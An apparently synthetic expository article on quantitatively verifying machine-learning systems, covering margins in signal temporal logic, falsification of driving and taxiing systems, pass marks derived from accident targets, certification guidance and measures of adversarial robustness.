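# Quantitative verification of machine-learning systems: measuring robustness and accuracy without agreed metrics

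## Why verifying a learned model calls for numbers rather than yes or no

Quantitative verification of machine-learning systems means checking a learned model against a stated requirement and reporting the result as a number, such as a distance from failure, a failure rate or a score. It grew out of formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers state mathematically what a system must do and then use software to prove that the system does it. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and programmers have used it to find bugs and security holes in ordinary software. The method is poorly suited to learned models because their behaviour comes from fitting example data rather than from written rules, and they still make some mistakes however long they are trained.

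### Boolean verification and a braking system

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the classical procedure, which starts with a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A program called a verifier determines whether the system satisfies the specification in that environment and returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the specification. Some tools also back a "yes" with a proof. This kind of checking is called Boolean verification, and it doesn't measure the degree to which a system satisfies or violates its specification.

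In an automatic emergency braking system, a camera at the front of a car feeds images to a neural network, which marks pedestrians and other obstacles, and a controller applies the brakes when one comes too close. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, gives a one-line requirement for such a system, that whenever the car is moving, its distance to any object must exceed a fixed minimum. If the minimum is 2 metres, a counterexample might be a run at 50 km/h on a wet road in which a pedestrian steps out and the gap shrinks to 1.4 metres. An engineer can replay that run and look for the fault.

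The 2-metre rule is precise because it concerns the whole car. The camera network is harder to specify. It should report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one, and proving that it does would require defining, for every possible array of pixel values, whether that array shows a pedestrian. The definition would have to exclude a poster of a man at a bus stop but include a child three-quarters hidden by a van. No one knows how to write a formula that separates the two by pixel values alone, and Seshia and colleagues think such a specification is very hard, if not impossible, to write for any task that mimics human perception. They instead specify the car's behaviour and derive constraints on the network's inputs from that. But they say these constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and do not amount to a specification of the network.

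In practice, labelled data takes the place of the missing definition. The camera network is a classifier, a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, here "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". People label a large collection of images, and the developers train the network on most of them and keep the rest as a test set. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the network labels correctly, so 9,700 correct labels out of 10,000 give an accuracy of 97%. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) observe that the training set specifies the task, as a list of rules and requirements would in ordinary software. Their survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, compares machine-learning practice with engineering safety standards. They also cite a review of automotive safety methods by Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40% of the methods for software do not apply to learned models.

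Data is a weak specification because it gives the right answer for only a finite list of images. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. The usual substitute is to require correct behaviour within a small region around each training example.

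Mohseni and colleagues note that learned models typically keep a residual error rate on the test set and make further errors once deployed. If the specification requires a network to label every image correctly, networks with 60%, 97% and 99.5% accuracy all violate it. A yes-or-no check against that specification therefore cannot help anyone choose among them or decide whether any of them may be used on the road.

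The obvious fix is to measure how often the network errs, which requires an input distribution, a rule for how likely each kind of input is. For the car, it would describe the mix of day and night, city and motorway, rain and sun. The true error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn from this distribution. Since the distribution is usually unknown, developers can't compute the true error directly, so they estimate it by the error on the test set. The estimate holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images on the road. Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers collected the images in summer, when few patients have the disease, but doctors then use the network in winter, when many do.

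### The argument for numeric answers

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry made the general case for quantitative verification in July 2016, in the first version of their paper. They placed it under one of their five obstacles to verified AI, building fast enough computational engines. A self-driving car combines continuous physics with discrete software, and modelling the people around it may require probabilities. Some of its requirements are Boolean, but others concern robustness and performance, which are matters of degree. The three researchers observed that most verification methods answered Boolean questions, so they called for verifiers whose output is "not just YES/NO but a numeric value".

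Formal-methods researchers specify goals in logic, which a run of the system either satisfies or does not, while machine-learning engineers use cost or reward functions, which training minimizes or maximizes. A verifier that handles only logic therefore cannot accept the objective the model was trained on.

Mohseni and colleagues define quantitative verification in nearly the same way, as verification that assigns "quality values" to a system where a Boolean method would give a verdict, but they justify it by the complexity of machine-learning algorithms. If complexity were the only reason, faster computers would one day make yes-or-no answers sufficient. Residual error makes numbers necessary however fast computers become, because even an infinitely fast verifier would report "violated" for every pedestrian detector, and the manufacturer would still want to know by how much.

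One advantage of Boolean specifications is that they compose. If the network never misses a pedestrian within 30 metres, and the controller always stops the car in time for a pedestrian reported within 30 metres, then the car always stops in time for any pedestrian within 30 metres. Combining success rates gives only a range. If the network and the controller each work in 99% of cases, the pair works in between 98% and 99%, depending on whether their failures coincide. With ten such parts, the range is 90% to 99%.

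Numerical results help testers decide where to search for failures. Suppose a test team runs a driving simulator thousands of times, looking for a run that breaks the 2-metre rule. If the simulator reports only "satisfied", all passing runs look alike and the team can do little better than guess. If it also reports the smallest gap in each run, the team can search near a run that came within 2.1 metres rather than one that stayed 9 metres away, and an optimisation algorithm can vary speed and lighting to reduce the gap. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call this formulating verification as optimisation. They think it is especially important because even Boolean verification of such systems is likely to be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They cite industrial automotive systems as evidence that this kind of search works.

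Setting a pass mark, the value a number must reach for the model to be accepted, turns any number into a yes or no, but the number itself stays useful if the pass mark changes. *BaB-prob* (2025), a verifier for neural networks, gives a yes or no of this kind. It adds small random noise to a correctly classified input and checks whether the network keeps a desired margin with at least a stated probability. A regulator who later wants 99.9% instead of 99% can reuse a measured probability, whereas a result of "satisfied" at 99% doesn't show whether the model meets the new target.

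The argument for numbers does not apply equally to every learned model. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the oldest benchmark in neural-network verification, a collision-avoidance network for aircraft that takes five measurements and returns one of five advisories. Its engineers could write down nine properties. One is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Because the network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, a Boolean specification is possible and useful. The case for numbers is strongest for perception, where no such list of properties exists.

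### Distances in older verification research

Verification began to move beyond yes-or-no answers well before anyone tried to verify neural networks. In the 1990s researchers built system models that included probabilities or clocks, such as probabilistic automata and timed automata, and wrote tools to check their properties. Other researchers, working first on probabilistic systems, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a distance.

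*A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (Fahrenberg, 2022) develops the idea in general form and illustrates it with a railway crossing. The specification requires the gates to close 60 seconds before the train arrives. In design A they close 60 seconds before, in design B 58 seconds, and in design C only 1 second. A Boolean tool accepts A and rejects both B and C. If distance from the specification is measured by how many seconds late the gates close, A is at 0, B at 2 and C at 59. An engineer can then see that B may be tolerable, or easy to fix, while C is dangerous. The distance also preserves the Boolean verdict, since zero means "satisfied" and any larger number means "violated".

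Some faults can be infinitely large. Fahrenberg also describes a mail system that must deliver each message within a time limit. An implementation that delivers late is a finite distance from the specification, but one that may go on checking a message forever has a structural error, and its distance can be infinite.

Researchers have used many different distances, and what a given value means depends on the application. Fahrenberg therefore treats the distance as an input to the verification problem, which the user must supply alongside the specification. This works well in theory, but it makes test reports harder to compare, because two evaluators can start from the same specification, choose different distances, and get different results even though both calculate correctly.

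### Perturbations, norms and what a verifier guarantees

Measuring robustness involves the same freedom of choice. A classifier is robust at a given image if small changes to the image do not change its answer. Each change is a perturbation, and the perturbation set contains all the changed images for which the classifier must keep its answer. Defining "small" requires a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size.

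A robustness figure is close to meaningless without the norm used to measure changes to the input, because which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm. If three pixels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255 change by +3, −4 and 0, the maximum norm is the largest single change, 4. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The two norms are close here but can differ widely on a real photograph. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels holds 1.8 million brightness values. If every value rises by 1, which no human would notice, the maximum norm is 1 and the Euclidean norm is about 1,342. If only one value changes, by 50, both norms are 50. The single altered value is therefore the far larger change under the maximum norm but the far smaller one under the Euclidean norm.

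Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, show how robustness can take either a Boolean or a numeric form. The Boolean form fixes the largest allowed change, ε (epsilon), and checks whether the right label keeps the highest score for every image within ε of the original. The numeric form is the size of the smallest change that makes the network err, which determines the Boolean result at every ε rather than only at the chosen one.

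A verifier that cannot finish the calculation may return "unknown". Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use an approximation of the network that includes outputs it can never produce. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) instead reserves "sound" for verifiers that produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. Under this definition, a tool that sometimes reports a spurious counterexample is unsound, even if it is sound but incomplete under Liu and colleagues' definitions.

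Soundness also concerns the network as a mathematical object, whereas the network on the car's chip computes with rounded numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this difference to provably mislead every sound verifier known to the researchers.

The field's annual competition still scores tools on their verdicts, with no separate score for a property that almost holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools received networks and properties, with a time limit for each. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150.

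Cases close to the boundary still gave the organisers trouble. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore, in principle, prove a property while another produced a counterexample to a slightly loosened version of it, and the judges could count both as correct. The 2026 rules check each counterexample against the original constraints in one fixed software environment. If its output satisfies them only to within 0.0001, it earns full points but can't be used to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in extremely close cases may still depend on numerical details of how the network runs. A yes-or-no answer therefore also involves a measurement convention. Reporting a margin would at least have shown that these cases were very close.

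### Margins, frequencies and average scores

Evaluators mostly report three kinds of numbers about a learned model. A margin measures how far the system is from violating its specification, in metres, seconds or units of some norm. Examples include Fahrenberg's distances and the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. A frequency measures how often the specification fails over a stated distribution of inputs. An average score measures how well the system does its task across a test set, whether or not anyone has set a limit for that score.

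Accuracy is an average in which each image scores 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If the specification is "give the right label", an accuracy of 97% means a violation frequency of 3% on the same images. When the specification concerns something else, such as the distance to a pedestrian, accuracy no longer determines the violation frequency.

Researchers use "quantitative verification" to mean different things. Fahrenberg uses it for distances. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses it for counting the inputs that satisfy a property, whereas ordinary verification only establishes whether one exists. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it for guaranteed bounds on the probability that a property holds. A count can differ from a probability because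 a plain count gives every possible input equal weight. Nearly every possible array of pixels looks like static, so a network could err on a tiny fraction of all arrays and still miss half the pedestrians in a city.

The kinds of number can conflict, as a comparison of two braking systems shows. Suppose a laboratory tests each system in the same 1,000 simulated approaches to a pedestrian and records the smallest gap in each run. The required minimum is 2 metres. System A keeps a gap of 2.5 metres in 999 runs and hits the pedestrian in the other. System B keeps 3 metres in 950 runs and 1.8 metres in the other 50. If a wider gap counts as better performance, the mean gap can serve as the average score.

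| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean verdict | violated | violated |
| Worst margin | −2.0 m | −0.2 m |
| Frequency of violation | 0.1% | 5% |
| Mean gap | 2.50 m | 2.94 m |

The Boolean verdict is the same for both systems. A is fifty times better by frequency, but B is better by worst margin and by mean gap, and it never hit anybody. An evaluator who reported only the frequency would have recommended A, even though it had hit someone.

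## Writing the requirement as a number with a pass mark

The 2-metre rule for the two braking systems has a single condition, so the margin of a run is its smallest gap minus 2 metres. Most requirements join several conditions with "and" or "or" and set time limits. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing such requirements about quantities that change over time, such as distance or speed. It also has rules for computing a single number from a requirement and a recording of one run.

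### From a sentence to a margin

The number is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues) credits the standard rules for calculating it to Fainekos and Pappas. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) extended those rules to account for shifts in time. Researchers usually call the number the "robustness" of the run, but "margin" is less confusing because robustness also means a classifier's resistance to small changes in its input.

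| In the requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
| A comparison, such as "distance is at least 5 m" | The difference: distance minus 5 |
| not A | The margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| always A, within a time window | The smallest margin of A in the window |
| eventually A, within a time window | The largest margin of A in the window |

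One requirement might be "always keep at least 5 metres from the vehicle in front". If the distances at one-second intervals are 30, 18, 9, 6.5 and 7 metres, subtracting 5 from each gives 25, 13, 4, 1.5 and 2. Because the requirement must always hold, the margin is the smallest of these values, +1.5 metres. If the car had come as close as 4.8 metres, the margin would have been −0.2 metres. In symbols, with d(t) for the distance at time t, the margin is the minimum over t of d(t) − 5.

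The rules also work when one time condition sits inside another. Suppose an aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the runway's centreline in the first 2 seconds and then stay there. At one-second intervals it is 6, 3, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 metres away. Subtracting each distance from 1.5 gives −4.5, −1.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. The value for "stay there" is the smallest difference from a given moment to the end of the run, which is −4.5 from the start, −1.5 from second 1 and 0.3 from second 2. The value for "in the first 2 seconds" is the largest of these three, so the margin is +0.3 metres. With a deadline of 1 second, it would be −1.5 metres.

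A small change to the time window can reverse a verdict. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. One run fails with a margin of about −0.2 because the car reaches 120.2 at second 20. Another passes with a margin of about +0.4 because the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, but it would fail if the window were slightly longer, since the car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards.

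Whenever the margin is nonzero, its sign agrees with the Boolean verdict, a property that researchers call soundness. Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* that a run with a margin of exactly zero may satisfy or violate the requirement, and that an arbitrarily small change in the recorded signal can flip the verdict.

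Zero is the natural pass mark, but an engineer can set a higher one to allow for measurement error. If each measured distance is wrong by at most 1 metre, the margin is also wrong by at most 1 metre, so a run that meets a pass mark of +1 metre satisfies the 5-metre rule despite the error. A run with a margin of +1.5 metres would pass, but one with a margin of +0.4 metres would fail, even though its recorded distances never fell below 5 metres.

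### Searching for the run with the lowest margin

A margin describes only one run, but a car can meet endless combinations of speed, weather and traffic. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry recommended using optimisation to search for violations, which is usually called falsification. The tester sets a range for each condition that can vary, and a search program tries new values in the simulator until a margin falls below zero or the search reaches a preset limit. The minima and maxima used to calculate the margin give it kinks and many separate low points, so most tools use search methods that do not need derivatives.

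A search that finds no violation does not rule out violations in untested runs. The lowest margin found is only an upper bound on the true lowest margin, so a better search may find a lower one. Search tools differ greatly in how many simulations they need to find a violation. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose the inputs and compared it with existing tools on competition benchmarks. The model needed fewer simulations on average for 14 of 21 requirements. For six requirements, its first input typically caused a violation. A purely numerical method could hardly do this, because it has no information before its first simulation, whereas the language model was given signal names such as "throttle" and "speed" and could use their meanings. Two evaluators with the same simulator, requirement and budget of 50 simulations may therefore report different lowest margins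 for the same car if they use different search tools.

Searches can also get stuck near one promising input. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool for systems with neural-network controllers. It searches around inputs with low margins and also keeps inputs that exercise new parts of the network's behaviour. Other tools attempt a proof instead of a search. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a friendly competition in which four such tools tackled 12 benchmarks with learned components, such as neural-network controllers.

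Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used VerifAI, an open-source falsification toolkit, to look for failures in a full industrial system, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway. A camera on the right wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a handwritten controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers wanted to start runs up to 8 metres away, so they relaxed the requirement to allow the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

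They simulated more than 4,000 runs, randomly varying the starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%.

The researchers used the margins to help find out why. Almost all runs in the late morning had positive margins, while the aircraft consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. Margins also dropped to about −30 for starting points between 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. Poor results on clear, bright afternoons were harder to explain. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow appeared in the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

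Fremont and colleagues then replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and repeated the failed runs. Every run met the requirement, so the network had caused all the failures. They retrained it on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions. One retrained version met the requirement in 82% of runs and left the runway in 3.9%. Another, trained on a more evenly spread sample of conditions, met it in 83% and left the runway in 0.6%. The two versions are almost equal when judged only by whether the margin is positive, but the second left the runway less than a sixth as often.

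These percentages depend on the conditions the researchers chose. They sampled times uniformly between 6 am and 6 pm, included rain in a third of runs, and started the aircraft pointing up to 30° away from the centreline. Aircraft in service presumably start better aligned, so 55.2% does not estimate how often TaxiNet would have succeeded at an airport.

Many errors by a learned component do no harm to the system around it. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) separated harmless errors from dangerous ones in a simulated emergency braking system. The system's radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on an image classifier to notice a car ahead. The researchers simulated the system with a classifier that is always right and again with one that is always wrong. Some starting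 speeds and distances were safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second. The classifier's answer can decide whether the car crashes only in these cases, so the researchers looked for misclassified images there.

In one case the car approached a stationary vehicle at 25 mph from 40 metres away. The image was dim, with the vehicle in the middle of the road, and the classifier failed to detect it. The margin was −24.60. The requirement was that the distance stay above zero, so such a large negative value presumably means the simulated car drove through the obstacle. Other misclassifications were harmless, with margins between +7.40 and +9.93. A classifier's accuracy score would count all these errors equally.

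A positive margin in a simulator also does not guarantee one on the road. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They then repeated selected cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy at a test facility in California. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. The other 6.7% were unsafe there, which is a reason to set the pass mark for simulated runs above zero.

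### Combining metres with other units

Taking a minimum causes trouble when the conditions have different units. Suppose a car must keep at least 5 metres from the vehicle in front and must never brake harder than 6 m/s². In run A the smallest gap is 6.5 metres and the hardest braking is 5.2 m/s², so the margins are 1.5 metres and 0.8 m/s². In run B the figures are 5.6 metres and 4 m/s², so the margins are 0.6 metres and 2 m/s². "And" takes the smaller number, which is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so run A looks better even though the first number is in m/s² and the second is in metres.

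Another engineer measures braking in g, where 1 g is 9.81 m/s². The braking margins become 0.08 for run A and 0.20 for run B, which makes braking the smaller margin in both runs. Run B now looks better, although both cars drove exactly as before. Changing the units never changes the sign of a margin, so a pass mark of zero is unaffected, but rankings and all other pass marks depend on the units.

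Falsification also becomes harder, because if the braking margin is always the smaller number, the search program gets no information about the gap and may devote the whole search to braking. Chen and colleagues call this the scale problem and mention attempts to overcome it with Monte Carlo tree search.

The simplest fix is normalisation, which divides each margin by a reference value in the same units. Dividing by the limits themselves, 5 metres and 6 m/s², gives run A margins of 0.30 and 0.13 and run B margins of 0.12 and 0.33. Comparing each run's smaller margin puts A narrowly ahead, by 0.13 to 0.12. But an engineer might prefer to divide the gap margin by 2 metres, because gaps in the tests typically vary by about that much. A's margins are then 0.75 and 0.13 and B's are 0.30 and 0.33, which puts B clearly ahead. Normalisation removes the units but makes the result depend on the reference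 values, so evaluators should publish them with the result.

*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives each traffic rule violation scores between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the car obeyed the rule. These scores are useful for grading failures but cannot grade successes, because a car that passes a pedestrian with 5 centimetres to spare and one with 5 metres to spare both score 0.

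Rulebooks avoid converting between units. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule has its own measure of violation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) assumes that a car may need to break one rule for the sake of something more important. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), for example, a car that crosses the lane divider by a maximum of 1 metre can have a violation score of 1 metre for "stay in lane".

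Suppose the rulebook ranks "keep clear of pedestrians" above "stay in lane". One car swerves 1 metre across the divider and gives a pedestrian the required clearance. Another stays in its lane and passes 0.3 metres too close to the pedestrian. The swerving car ranks higher, and nobody has to decide how many metres of lane crossing are worth one metre of clearance.

The disadvantage is that priorities are absolute, so a 1-centimetre breach of the higher rule outweighs any breach of the lower one, even a swerve into oncoming traffic, unless another rule covers the swerve. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked against each other. If one car does better on the first and another on the second, the rulebook may not determine which car drove better. Since a rulebook only ranks runs, an assessor who has to accept or reject a car still needs a pass mark for each rule.

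### Counting more than the worst moment

Under the standard rules, "always" depends only on the worst moment. A car that dips to 4.8 metres for one second and a car that stays at 4.8 metres throughout both have a margin of −0.2 metres. "And" has the same defect, because a run that fails one condition by 0.2 and a run that fails ten conditions by 0.2 each get the same result.

A plain average over time isn't a sound fix, because it can be positive even when the requirement is violated. If the distances are 30, 18, 9, 4.8 and 7 metres, the differences from 5 average +8.76, although the car broke the rule at 4.8 metres. Chen and colleagues found a less obvious version of this error in a published method that adds up margins over time. They constructed a three-step run that violates its requirement and still scores +8. When they used the method for falsification on five test problems, it found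 no violations. They suspect that its scores stayed positive even for runs that broke the requirement.

One sound alternative that Chen and colleagues propose takes the smallest margin if the run satisfies an "always" requirement and adds up the shortfalls if it does not. The car that dips to 4.8 metres once still scores −0.2, but a car that stays at 4.8 metres for five one-second readings scores −1. The total depends on how often the recorder takes a reading, so two readings per second would give −2.

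The same researchers compared eleven scoring methods and found none that was best throughout. One of them returns a fixed positive number for success and a fixed negative number for failure, so it gives no more information than yes or no. They repeated part of an earlier experiment on a simulated car, with ten attempts per requirement and at most 300 simulations per attempt. A graded score made a decisive difference for one of the nine requirements, the speed limit of 120. The yes-or-no method never found a violation of that limit, while the standard minimum-and-maximum rules found one in 8 of 10 attempts and the method that adds up shortfalls found one in 9. On the other eight requirements, the yes-or-no method succeeded in at least 9 of 10 attempts.

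When the duration of a condition matters, it is better to include it in the requirement. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that sums the time for which a condition is true and compares the total with a threshold. A requirement could then be that the gap is at least 5 metres for a total of at least 19.5 seconds in a 20-second approach. This would allow up to half a second at any distance, including zero, so the engineer would also need to set a minimum gap that applies throughout the approach.

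### Deriving a pass mark from a hazard

Bortolussi and colleagues define two separate quantities for systems that behave randomly. The expected margin is the average margin over all the runs the system might produce, and the satisfaction probability is the chance that a run meets the requirement. No way of calculating a margin turns it into a probability, and a better average margin doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Of the two braking systems, system B kept the wider average gap but broke the 2-metre rule fifty times as often.

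Safety targets usually limit how often accidents may happen. To get a pass mark for a learned component from such a target, an engineer works backwards from the accident. Suppose a manufacturer tolerates 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour from undetected pedestrians, or one in ten million hours of driving. A pedestrian steps into the car's path 0.1 times per hour. The car has a camera and a second sensor, such as a radar, and fails to brake only if both miss the pedestrian. To be cautious, the engineer assumes that every such failure causes an accident. Then:

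accidents per hour = encounters per hour × camera's miss rate × share of the camera's misses that the second sensor also misses

If the second sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, independently of the camera, then the camera's miss rate p must satisfy 0.1 × p × 10⁻³ ≤ 10⁻⁷. So p can be at most 10⁻³, or 1 pedestrian in 1,000.

Independence is a strong assumption, because heavy rain or an unusual posture can make both sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the second sensor misses 1 in 10 of the pedestrians that the camera misses, then p can be at most 10⁻⁵, a hundred times lower than under independence. This is true even though the second sensor may still miss only 1 in 1,000 pedestrians overall. In the worst case, the second sensor misses everyone the camera misses, and adding it doesn't relax the camera's target.

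| Share of the camera's misses that the second sensor also misses | Highest acceptable miss rate for the camera |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent sensors) | 10⁻³ |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ |
| All | 10⁻⁶ |

This share is hard to measure because the engineer can estimate it only from camera misses, which are rare. A camera that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 will produce about ten misses in 10,000 encounters. If the second sensor detects all ten of those pedestrians, the true share could be 1 in 1,000, but it could easily be 1 in 20. Showing that the camera's own miss rate is as low as 10⁻⁵ also takes hundreds of thousands of encounters.

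The pass mark also depends on where the car drives. In a city centre where pedestrians step out once an hour instead of once every ten hours, every miss rate in the table must be ten times lower, so a camera supplier cannot say that a camera is good enough without knowing the car, its other sensors and its roads.

The miss rates in this calculation are per encounter, but a labelled test set usually gives a miss rate per image, and engineers need to avoid confusing the two. A camera that takes 10 images per second has 30 chances to detect a pedestrian during a 3-second approach. If it missed half of all images, independently each time, it would miss all 30 about once in a billion encounters. If it still missed half of all images, but missed either every image of a given pedestrian or none, it would miss half of all pedestrians. Real cameras fall between these extremes, and the miss rate per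 image alone doesn't show where.

The engineer also needs a pass mark for false alarms, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one. Suppose the manufacturer tolerates one needless emergency stop per 1,000 hours. At 10 images per second, the camera takes 36 million images in that time. If a single false detection triggered the brakes, the detector could raise a false alarm in at most about 3 in 100 million images. Requiring several detections in a row would relax this limit, but it would also delay braking and make misses more likely.

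### What aviation and automotive guidance requires

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain why existing safety standards are hard to apply to learned components. The group included engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railway company SNCF. One reason, besides the role of data, is that learning algorithms involve randomness, while conventional software is essentially deterministic. The group lists probabilistic assessment first among seven main challenges for certification.

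Aviation has numerical targets for whole aircraft. For large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects a catastrophic failure condition to have a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers can divide that allowance among hardware components that wear out or break at random. They don't normally assign a failure rate to software. The more severe a possible failure would be, the more rigorously they must develop and check the software. Learned models fit this division badly because they are software but have an error rate that developers can measure.

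In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to start with a safety assessment of the whole system. They must choose performance metrics for the learned component, connect them to that assessment, and provide evidence that the measured performance will hold on new data. ED-324/ARP6983, a process standard drafted jointly by the European body EUROCAE and SAE International, also starts from system requirements and derives the learned component's requirements from them.

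For cars, the main guidance is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, then argue from test results and other evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither EASA's concept paper nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a miss rate or accuracy that every model must reach, and a process standard such as ED-324/ARP6983 mainly prescribes development activities. Developers have to calculate the figure themselves, so two manufacturers could use the same camera and follow the same guidance but set pass marks that differ by a factor of a hundred because they made different assumptions about the second sensor.

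## Choosing a measure of robustness

A pedestrian detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on clean test images may miss far more when noise, rain or an attacker alters the images. An engineer who wants the detector to meet its accuracy requirement under such changes also needs a robustness requirement, and researchers have proposed many ways to measure robustness. The choice of measure can determine which model an evaluator accepts, because two reasonable measures can rank the same two models differently.

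### Measures based on the critical radius

Most of these measures start from the critical radius of an input, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the model answer wrongly. For an input x with correct label y, it is

r(x) = the smallest value of ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ that the model does not label y

where ‖ ‖ stands for the chosen norm. If the model already mislabels x, the radius is zero. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and use the maximum norm. A critical radius of 0.04 then means that the model gives the right label as long as every pixel changes by less than 0.04, or about 10 of the 255 brightness steps.

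A critical radius describes one input. To describe a model, evaluators combine the radii of many test inputs.

| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε | Share of inputs with r(x) > ε | How often the model withstands every change up to ε |
| Adversarial frequency at ε | Share of inputs with r(x) ≤ ε | How often some change up to ε causes an error |
| Adversarial severity at ε | Mean of r(x) over inputs with r(x) ≤ ε | How small a change is enough, among inputs that fail |
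| Mean critical radius | Mean of r(x) over all inputs | How large a change the model withstands on average |
| Robustness margin at σ | The value that r(x) falls below for a share σ of inputs | How large a change all but a share σ of inputs withstand |

Bastani and colleagues proposed adversarial frequency and severity in 2016. Frequency is 1 minus robust accuracy. Severity has a confusing name, because a higher value is better. It means that even the inputs that fail need a larger change to do so. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, lists other names for robust accuracy, including "astuteness", "adversarial accuracy" and "certified accuracy". Many researchers use "certified accuracy" more narrowly, for the share of inputs on which a verifier has proved robustness, which can be lower than the true robust accuracy.

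Suppose a laboratory measures two models on the same five images. Model A has critical radii of 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10, and model B has a critical radius of 0.04 on all five.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 | 60% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 | 60% | 0% |
| Adversarial severity at ε = 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Mean critical radius | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Smallest critical radius | 0 | 0.04 |

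At ε = 0.03, B is robust on every image and A fails on two. At ε = 0.05, A does better, because 0.05 exceeds all of B's radii but is well below A's three largest. A also has the larger mean radius, even though it mislabels one unaltered image.

The mean is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, so it combines robust accuracy at every possible ε. For A, the area is 80% × 0.01 + 60% × 0.08 + 40% × 0.01 = 0.06. Most of that comes from changes larger than 0.03, so if no change above 0.03 can occur in service, most of A's mean measures robustness that isn't needed.

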